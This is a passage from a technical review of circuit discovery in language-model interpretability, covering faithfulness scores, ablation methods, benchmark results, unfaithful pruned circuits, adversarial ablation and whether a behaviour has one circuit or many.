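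This test corresponds to the case of the original criterion where K is the whole circuit. It needs no search, and it would detect that C₁ is only half of the mechanism in the parallel example. But it can miss a backup for one step of a longer process. Suppose a task needs two steps, A does the first, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the second. Ablating the circuit {A, B₁} stops the behaviour because nothing else can do the first step, so the circuit appears complete. Removing only B₁, however, breaks the circuit but not the full model, which can still use B₂.

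### Normalised faithfulness and scores above 1

Arora and colleagues, like many others, measure faithfulness on a scale with two fixed points:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the metric, often the logit difference, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. The formula has the same form as the normalised patching effect, with the fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run.

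The 87% for the IOI circuit is a plain ratio, F(C)/F(M), which equals f only if the fully ablated model scores zero. With ABC prompts, that score should be close to zero. But if the ablated parts receive outputs from a prompt with the opposite answer, m(∅) may be −3.5 when m(M) is 3.5. A circuit that scores 2.8 then has a plain ratio of 80% and a normalised faithfulness of 90%.

Normalised faithfulness can also be far above 1. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M handles garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a reading that later turns out to be wrong. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can be followed by a comma if the politician signed the bill, or by "was" if "the bill" starts a new clause. Their metric was the difference in probability between the two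 continuations.

Their circuits are made of features that a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, extracts from the model's activations. The circuit for sentences of this type has 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. Another circuit, for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", has 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20.

A score of 3.48 means the circuit's preference, measured from the fully ablated baseline, was about 3.5 times as strong as the model's. This can happen when a circuit omits components that oppose the preferred answer. Suppose some features add 10 percentage points to the preference for the comma and others subtract 8, leaving a preference of 2 points. A circuit that includes 7 of the 10 points and none of the opposing features would have a faithfulness of 3.5.

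Hanna and Mueller conclude from both scores that their circuits lack important features, and they don't claim to have described the full mechanism. A faithfulness score close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma 2 2B, another model they tested. They had interpreted every feature in the Pythia circuits by hand, so a more faithful circuit would have been much harder to explain.

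### Scoring methods across circuit sizes

A single faithfulness score also depends on how many components the researcher decided to keep. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore scores a method for finding circuits instead of one circuit. The method ranks a model's edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It then computes two areas:

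CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the model exactly. Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because earlier researchers had used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding all the parts that affect it.

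The integrals give most of the weight to very large circuits. Half of each score comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, where the benchmark measures only the two end points and joins them with a straight line. If a method's circuits recovered nothing at up to half of the edges, its CMD would be about 0.75, which is what random rankings scored on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. If they recovered nothing at up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% on, its CMD would be only 0.014. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges, so readers can learn little from differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in CMD about circuits small enough for people to understand.

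Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the IOI task using a known circuit, so they could check the rankings directly. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above one from outside it. The table compares several methods on the two tests.

| How the method scores components | CMD in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
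|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Resampling each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted outputs | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, means | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Attribution patching on whole nodes, corrupted outputs | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On CMD, methods that used outputs from the corrupted prompt did far better than those that used means or optimal constants. The benchmark also ablates with corrupted outputs when it measures faithfulness, which gave those methods an advantage, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on the ablation used for testing, means and optimal constants did slightly better. This is only one artificial case, but it suggests that the large gap on CMD comes more from matching the test's ablation than from finding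 the right edges.

Resampling each edge measures its effect exactly, yet it ranked the known circuit's edges worse than chance. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. The method also tests each edge alone, which can poorly predict the effect of ablating many edges together. Node-level methods did badly partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so their circuits can't be as small as edge-level ones.

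### Results since the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. The organisers scored them on a private test set, which for the IOI task contains names and objects absent from the public data. The table gives the IOI results for GPT-2 small, with one of the benchmark's strongest existing methods in the first row.

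| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over the inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Average of four scoring methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Dropping edges with unstable scores, with other changes to the selection | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Scoring whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 2.24 |

The method in the third row recomputes the scores on resampled training data and drops edges that help in some samples and hurt in others. Its CMD scores were strong on most tasks, while the average of four methods had the best CPR in this setting. The path method did well here but poorly on the IOI task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, with a CMD of 0.57 and a CPR of 0.35. The organisers found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. Many combinations of model and task have no entry, and the organisers didn't compare running times.

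The two columns must describe different circuits, because for any one set of circuits, CPR differs from 1 by at most the CMD. A CPR of 2.43 therefore implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The methods presumably select edges differently for each score, keeping the most helpful ones for CPR and the most influential ones of either sign for CMD. If so, a CPR of 2.43 suggests that the method is good at leaving out components that oppose the answer, including the negative heads. This is useful for finding the parts that support a behaviour, but such circuits do not show how the full model produces its score.

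Arora and colleagues have since reported that another attribution method, RelP, performs best on the benchmark. RelP replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations when it computes gradients. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs ten in their setup.

### Changing the test of the IOI circuit

The benchmark fixes the ablation, but in most circuit studies researchers choose their own. Miller and colleagues compared seven such studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one part of its procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit under different procedures, measuring the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retains.

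| Change to the procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablating edges outside the circuit instead of heads | substantially higher |
| Using outputs from single ABC prompts instead of means | lower |
| Ignoring token positions | lower |
| Averaging over more ABC prompts | higher |
| Testing on BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | higher |
| Averaging the ratios instead of dividing the averages | substantially higher |

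The original test ablated heads, which left some connections outside the proposed circuit intact. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They find this concerning because this version of the test is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. The score may be this high because some of the extra connections lower the logit difference, so removing them raises it. In the informal causal scrubbing experiment, however, restricting the circuit to its own routes was associated with a lower score, so it is unclear whether removing the extra connections raises or lowers the score.

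**Positions.** A test that ignores the circuit's positions keeps or ablates each head at every position in the prompt. Scores were consistently lower with this method, even though it keeps the circuit's heads active at more positions. The heads' outputs at the extra positions may push the model away from the right answer.

Wang and colleagues computed each template's mean from only about seven ABC prompts. Each prompt's names make up about a seventh of that mean, so the inserted vector contains traces of particular wrong names. A mean over a single prompt is the same as a resample ablation, which fits the finding that resampling and small samples both lower the score. The original 87% would therefore have been higher with a larger sample.

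The indirect object comes before the subject in ABBA prompts ("When Mary and John") and after it in BABA prompts ("When John and Mary"). The circuit retained more of the logit difference on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, which an average over both types doesn't show.

**Order of averaging.** Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. The alternative is to compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. An invented case with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be:

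| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit as a share of the model | 300% | 50% | 175% |

Dividing the averages gives 3/3.5, or 86%, while averaging the ratios gives 175%. The average of the ratios is less stable because it gives great weight to prompts on which the model has almost no preference. But the ratio of the averages does not show that the circuit was wrong by 2 logits on one prompt and 3 on the other.

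Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real data. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, but it does not match the model on many individual prompts. An explanation of how the model does the task should hold for most single sentences, so this mismatch is a more serious weakness than it appears from the average of 87%. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

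### Two other circuits

Like the IOI circuit, a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions scores differently depending on how it is tested. Miller and colleagues studied it in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. Its discoverers had specified its edges and token positions but tested whole heads at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit scored much better if they replaced activations with means rather than with outputs from other prompts. Keeping the heads only at the specified positions lowered the scores considerably, which suggests that the circuit is also important at other positions.

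The choice of ablation method mattered most for a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The circuit named the right sport on 0% of prompts under resample ablation, but did far better under mean ablation. The corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled components supported a wrong answer. Under mean ablation, even the fully ablated model got about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing. The researchers who found this circuit wanted to know where the model looks up the fact and had not claimed to have the full circuit, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

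### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers also specify the ablation and the metric. Their clearest example is the compiled model whose correct circuit changes with the replacement used in the ablation. *MIB* makes a similar point about corrupted prompts. If the corrupted prompt replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than simply producing the right one.

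One reply is that a clear enough question has a right ablation, and the choice seems arbitrary only because the question is vague. This is true of several of the choices. For example, Miller and colleagues accept that zeros and means over matched prompts suit different questions about how the model produces a name. They also say that a circuit defined by edges and positions should be tested on edges and positions.

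They see no clearly correct choice between means and resampling, but a precise question helps here too. To measure how well the circuit does when the rest of the model has no information about the current prompt, the direct method is to draw many random replacements and average the resulting scores. Mean ablation gives the same answer only if the later steps are linear. On this view, the lower resample scores for the IOI circuit are more accurate, unless the replacements favour a particular wrong answer, as they did in the sports experiment.

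Other differences have nothing to do with the question. A mean over seven prompts is a less precise estimate than a mean over 100, and a researcher can report ABBA and BABA prompts separately. The reply is therefore right in principle and weakens the claim that there is often no correct method. But it doesn't solve the problem for published scores, because the papers reporting them rarely stated a question precise enough to settle these choices. Researchers can compare a figure such as 87% with another circuit's score only if both come from the same procedure.

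## Circuits that pass the test but are not what the model uses

A circuit can score well through a mechanism that the full model doesn't use, even when researchers agree on the prompts, the ablation and the metric. The risk is greatest when a program searches for the smallest circuit with a good score. Such a search keeps any parts that happen to give the right answer once the rest are ablated, and a model with 1,000 parts has about 10³⁰¹ subsets to choose from.

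*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a critical replication posted on the forum LessWrong, cites earlier research that ran a similar search on networks with random weights and found subnetworks that did well on image tasks. The networks had learned nothing, so the mechanism must have come from the choice of which parts to keep.

### How ablation can create a mechanism

Suppose that g is +1 when a sentence contains a woman's name and −1 when it contains a man's. One part of a model adds g to the logit of some word, and another part subtracts g, so the word's logit in the full model doesn't depend on the name. If half of the names are women's, the second part's mean contribution is zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation of that part then both leave a circuit in which the word's logit differs between women's and men's names, unlike in the full model.

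A large model has many parts with small side effects on any given word. A search can keep the parts whose effects add up to the desired answer and ablate those that would have cancelled them. This weakens Gao and colleagues' argument that unnatural values should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than help it. That may be true of a typical set of ablated parts, but an optimiser selects for the unusual sets whose ablation improves performance.

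The final layer norm can then enlarge whatever is left. Suppose 40 parts each add 0.5 towards the right answer and the layer norm divides the sum by 5, so the logit difference is 20/5 = 4. A circuit with only four of these parts adds 2, which would give a logit difference of 0.4 with the same divisor. But ablating everything else also shrinks the residual stream, which lowers the divisor. If it falls to 0.5, the logit difference is 4 again, and a tenth of the parts seem to do the whole task. In the replication, the residual stream just before the final layer norm was smaller in the pruned models than in the full ones.

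### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues wanted models whose circuits are small enough to read in full, so after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each node in their circuits is much smaller than an attention head. It is a single neuron, a single channel within an attention head, or a single entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.

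To find a circuit, they give every node an adjustable number. The node stays active if the number is positive, and otherwise they fix it at its mean. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the price of each node. The task loss is the average of −ln P for the right completion, and they look for the smallest circuit that reaches 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string of Python code with the matching quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

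Besides scoring the circuit alone, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged the full model's performance. They also used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict mistakes. This circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the unpruned model closed long nested lists wrongly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence than a low task loss, because it concerns the unpruned model and was not used to select the circuit. However, it covers only one of the 20 tasks, and the researchers had simplified that circuit by hand.

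They say that full confidence in a circuit would require some variant of causal scrubbing, a standard their circuits don't fully meet. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's logits before measuring the loss, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Rescaling can turn a logit difference of 0.4 into one of 4, just as a smaller layer norm divisor can, so a low loss doesn't show that the circuit by itself produces a logit difference of the right size.

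### What the replication found

The replication used two-layer models trained on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. These were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a simplified IOI task with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on the first two tasks, but only two of the three sparse models did on the third.

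The author then changed the pronoun task to a nonsensical one, in which the model should end a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability above 95% for the "right" word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

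The circuit for the real pronoun task was also misleading. It uses one attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the nodes that compute this pattern, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes that pruning kept are active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use attention to pick out the name.

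Some nodes changed their meaning when the rest of the model was gone:

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1651, layer 0 (IOI) | Negative on women's names | Positive on men's names |
| Node 244, layer 1 attention output (IOI) | Shows the gender of the first name at the last token | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| Node 1455, layer 1 MLP output (questions) | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not distinguish questions at the last token |

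The first case may be fairly harmless. The node's value is higher for men's names than for women's in both models, so later parts could get the same information from it. The other two are more serious because their nodes can't be doing the same job in the full model as in the circuit.

The most direct test used prompts that pruning had not seen. All the IOI prompts used for pruning paired a man's name with a woman's, so two different rules give the right pronoun:

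- Match the gender of the first name.
- Choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged". The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mainly follow the first rule. The author ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule.

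The gap between 89% and 81% could mean that the second name has some influence in the full model, so these circuits might reflect a real but minor part of its computation. They still misdescribe how the model does the task. Scores on the pruning prompts could not have revealed this, because both rules give the right answer on all of them. Researchers need to compare the circuit's answers with the full model's on prompts where the candidate rules disagree.

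### Whether the fault is in the pruning

The replication used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The author had switched because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss, but now thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. The results therefore show that this kind of search can produce false circuits, but not how many of Gao and colleagues' published circuits are false.

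Freezing the layer norm at its values from the full model made circuits much larger, which supports the idea that pruning had exploited the rescaling. But freezing it didn't reliably make the circuits more faithful. On same-gender prompts, the circuits did better in the larger of two models and worse in the smaller one. The author found this surprising and suggests that the search settings, which were tuned separately in each case, may have worked better in some cases by chance.

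Comparing the circuits with ablations of single nodes was also inconclusive. The author listed the 20 nodes whose individual ablation did the most damage, and every circuit examined lacked many of them. But the missing nodes often had activations that were hard to interpret, and the author suspects that they act like a constant bias that keeps later layers in their normal range. A circuit that omits them may still correctly describe how information about the names moves through the model.

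The author blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about sparse training, which can be evaluated separately. For example, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can understand individual weights of sparse models over all the training text, rather than on one task at a time.

A similar problem can arise without pruning. A cross-layer transcoder is a separately trained network that replaces a model's MLP layers with more readable features, each of which can write directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model whose known circuit takes several steps. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced these steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Here too, training rewarded a simple way of producing the right outputs, and the shortcuts were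 simpler than the model's actual circuit.

### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

In a comment on the replication, a researcher who had seen similar false circuits proposes to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once. Write K for the nodes in the circuit, and give every other node a setting m, which is 0 if the node is ablated and 1 if it stays active. There are then three possible tests:

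- **Complete ablation:** the loss L(K, m) with every m = 0.
- **Random ablation:** the average of L(K, m) over random settings.
- **Adversarial ablation:** the highest L(K, m) that an optimiser can find.

If the nodes outside K don't matter, the loss should stay low whichever of them are active. In the example with p and q, the circuit {p} passes only when q is ablated. An adversary would leave q active, the two would cancel, and the circuit would fail the test. Random ablation would also expose the problem, because q would be active about half the time. The commenter adds that using an adversary removes the need to freeze the layer norm, presumably because the adversary can leave enough nodes active to keep the residual stream large.

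An adversarial test would also catch omissions that offset one another. The 13-head version of the IOI circuit scored close to the full model even though it left out both the negative heads and the backup heads. An adversary could keep the negative heads active and ablate the backup heads, which should lower the score.

An adversary can also make a true circuit appear to fail. Suppose that the circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference, and that each of 100 irrelevant nodes adds either 0.1 or −0.1 at random on each prompt. An adversary that can choose separately for every prompt will ablate the nodes that raise the logit difference and keep the 50 or so that lower it. The nodes it keeps subtract about 5, so the logit difference falls to −2.

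The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one setting for a whole batch of prompts, so each node's random effects mostly average out. With 64 prompts in the batch, the best fixed choice in this example would lower the average logit difference by only about 0.5. But the restriction weakens the test, because a false circuit that fails on only a few prompts may now pass. The test's severity depends on the batch size, so researchers should report that size with any adversarial score.

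These ablations come from research on dividing a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) present the version with random ablations in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds adversarial ablations and applies the method to a whole language model with about 67 million parameters. In their announcement post, the researchers write that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding which parts affect the output, and that this casts some doubt on subnetworks found in other ways. They were assessing their own method on one small model, but their conclusion agrees with the replication's results.

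### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

The pruning runs that disagreed on same-gender prompts raise the more general question of whether the usual tests of a circuit allow only one explanation of a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The question is similar to asking whether a statistical model is identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one set of values for its parameters.

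Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. XOR allows several, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had 536 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

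Many of these probably differ only slightly, since adding a harmless neuron to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

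XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so the test is easy to pass, and a richer task might exclude most of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that someone has to show why the problem would disappear in them. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

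Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They used optimisation to find a circuit for the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges but share only 96, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Under zero ablation, both rank the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found this way.

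Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal runs, but their tests don't establish this. Accuracy under zero ablation shows what the edges can do without the rest of the model, and the replication showed that parts can change their role under those conditions. When they removed one of the two circuits from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, which suggests that the circuit matters. But the search also optimised for this result, so it isn't an independent check.

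One of their circuits suggests that a circuit can pass the test while working very differently from the full model. It has only three edges: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from the head to the output. It picks the right name on 86.7% of prompts, even though head 10.7 is a negative name mover that works against the right name in the full model.

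The head is known to lower the logit of each name it attends to. The circuit contains no edges to the head's queries or keys, so the head probably attends about equally to every token. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, John's logit would fall further, and the final layer norm could enlarge the small difference. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, using a head that normally works against the correct answer.

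Chen and colleagues also report that removing any two of the three edges from the otherwise intact model lowers accuracy from 100% to about 31%. This result is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments in which ablating all of head 10.7 raised the logit difference, so it needs an independent check.

Their other results suggest that part of the disagreement between circuits comes from lenient tests. They repeatedly ran two existing search methods on the IOI task, changing only arbitrary details such as the random starting point. One method removes edges one at a time, and the other uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

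| Search method | Condition | Edges found in every run | Edges found in any run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge at a time | Zero ablation | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| One edge at a time | Outputs from corrupted prompts | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| Gradient descent | Optimised for the right answer only | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Gradient descent | Optimised for KL divergence from the full model | 226 | 787 | 29% |

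In both methods, the circuits agreed much more when the ablation was less disruptive or when the circuit had to match the model's whole output, as measured by KL divergence. Chen and colleagues interpret the KL result differently. They think that matching the whole output forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task, and that these edges make the circuits look alike. Both explanations may be partly true. Even when the circuits agreed more, most edges appeared in only some of the runs.

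Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, as long as theirs works. But a claim that a particular head belongs to *the* circuit assumes that there is only one. If two circuits with few edges in common both pass the test, finding a head in one of them is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

### Circuits that fail on a variant of the task

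A circuit may also fail because the model handles different prompts in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For the IOI task, for example, they changed the number of people in the sentence or replaced the names with single letters. They used integrated gradients to find a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested it on other variants of the same task. They did this in GPT-2 small and two models with seven and eight billion parameters.

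They scored the circuits with the normalised faithfulness formula from the previous section. The metric is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a counterfactual prompt, and the outputs from that prompt also serve as the replacements. A circuit fails to transfer if, on the new variant, it scores lower than the circuit found on that variant by more than chance would explain. A circuit that fails may therefore score only modestly lower.

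Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer in both directions for any of the seven pairs. Some circuits scored much lower on another variant. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

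Rai and colleagues take the failures as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms within one task. They also mention a simpler explanation for pairs that transfer in only one direction, which is that the harder variant may need everything the easier one needs and more. The circuits also differ less than the scores suggest. In pairs that failed in both directions, the two circuits shared a median of 45% of the edges found in either one, compared with 54% in pairs that transferred both ways. A few missing edges may be enough to make a circuit fail.

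Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a single circuit can score well on prompts that the model handles by different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
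| Both, in equal numbers | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts did at least as well on each task as the specialised circuits. Only 28% of its edges appeared in both specialised circuits, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, so it was mostly two circuits combined. Someone who saw only its two scores could easily have mistaken it for a single general mechanism.

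Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching, according to which edges seem to matter for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, this completely separated IOI prompts from those of a different task without using any labels, but it was less reliable within a single task. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the groups matched the variants well, but the circuits found from those groups clearly divided the variants in only four cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

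## Deciding whether one head belongs

Ablation measures how much each head affects the logit difference. In GPT-2 small, the effects of the 144 heads range from large to negligible without an obvious gap, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for including heads in the circuit.

### Cut-offs

Zhang and Nanda set their cut-off at two standard deviations from the average effect to avoid relying on visual inspection. On the IOI task, every head this cut-off detected was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but it missed many of the circuit's other heads. Zhang and Nanda infer that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and extensive manual work.

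The rule compares each head with the others, so a head can enter or leave the circuit even if its own effect stays the same. Suppose, in a model with 144 heads, ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 1, ablating any of three others lowers it by 0.15, and ablating any of the rest has no effect. The cut-off is then about 0.18, and only the strongest head is included. If the strongest head's effect were 0.5 instead, the cut-off would fall to about 0.10 and all four heads would be included. The rule also can't select more than 36 of the 144 heads, because at most a quarter of any set of numbers can lie that far from their mean.

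Automated searches usually apply a fixed threshold. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a search called ACDC, which starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces the incoming edges one at a time with their values from the corrupted prompt. It removes an edge permanently if

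KL(model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(model ‖ circuit) < τ

where "circuit" means whatever remains at that point and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher τ removes more edges. For the task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Nothing in the algorithm determines τ, and Conmy and colleagues ran it with a range of values. For the two compiled models described earlier, they report that ACDC with zero ablation recovered the correct circuit at any positive τ. The threshold matters more in trained models, where many edges have small effects. *Self-Ablating Transformers* shows how loosely researchers can choose it. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which tests small models trained with a mechanism for switching off their own parts, sets τ to 0.03 throughout "for visualization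 purposes" and to standardise the comparison. (It also describes a lower τ as giving a sparser circuit, which is the wrong way round.)

With a fixed τ, ACDC can remove some edges and keep others that contribute equally, because small values of KL divergence grow roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose that ten edges contribute equally and in the same direction, and that removing the first raises the KL divergence by 0.001. Removing the second then adds 0.003, the third 0.005, and so on. With τ = 0.01, ACDC removes the first five edges it tests and keeps the other five, because removing the sixth would add 0.011. Which edges it keeps depends only on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues used a fixed order, from later layers to earlier ones, and found one case in which changing it affected the results.

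Other researchers fix either the size of the circuit, as Rai and colleagues did when they kept the top 5% of edges, or the score it has to reach. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) fixed the score in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which examines how four models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They ranked the edges with integrated gradients and took the smallest circuit they tested that reached a faithfulness of 85%.

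That circuit had 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. Keeping 5% of the edges in every model would have nearly tripled the Qwen circuit and left the others short of the 85% target. The sizes also depend on which circuits the researchers tested. The one they selected in Llama 3.2 3B scored 92%, so a smaller circuit of a size they didn't test might also have reached the target.

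### Edges that come and go

Researchers can reduce the influence of the cut-off by repeating the search. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a copying task, where the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four bands based on frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran three searches for each condition in each model.

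The circuits contained different edges, but edges found in only one band also helped in the others, so the differences may not mean that the models copy rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the searches found different but equivalent circuits, and they recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

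This recommendation makes membership depend less on any single run, but it can exclude something the model needs. If five edges are interchangeable and each search keeps one of them at random, each edge appears in about a fifth of the runs and the majority rule drops all five. The 99% figure suggests that this did little harm on the copying task. On other tasks, researchers would have to test the shared edges again before relying on them.

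Researchers also have to test the same thing that the search selected. A search over edges also yields a list of heads, namely those where the surviving edges start. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing edges of each listed component, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A good score from a test that keeps whole components is therefore evidence about those components, and may be weak evidence about the edges that put them on the list.

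### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A cut-off is easier to defend if it comes from a comparison with components that should not matter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into five statistical tests. In each, the researchers reject a null hypothesis if the data would be too unlikely under it (here, a probability below 5%).

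The tests covered two compiled circuits and four published ones: the IOI circuit, the greater-than circuit (which completes a range of years), the docstring circuit, and an induction circuit that continues repeated text in a two-layer model. The last column of the table includes only the published circuits.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Passes if the null is | Published circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
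| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts. | not rejected | None |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining score is unrelated to the full model's score. | not rejected | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing 90% of randomly added edges. | not rejected for any edge | Induction and, with a caveat, docstring |
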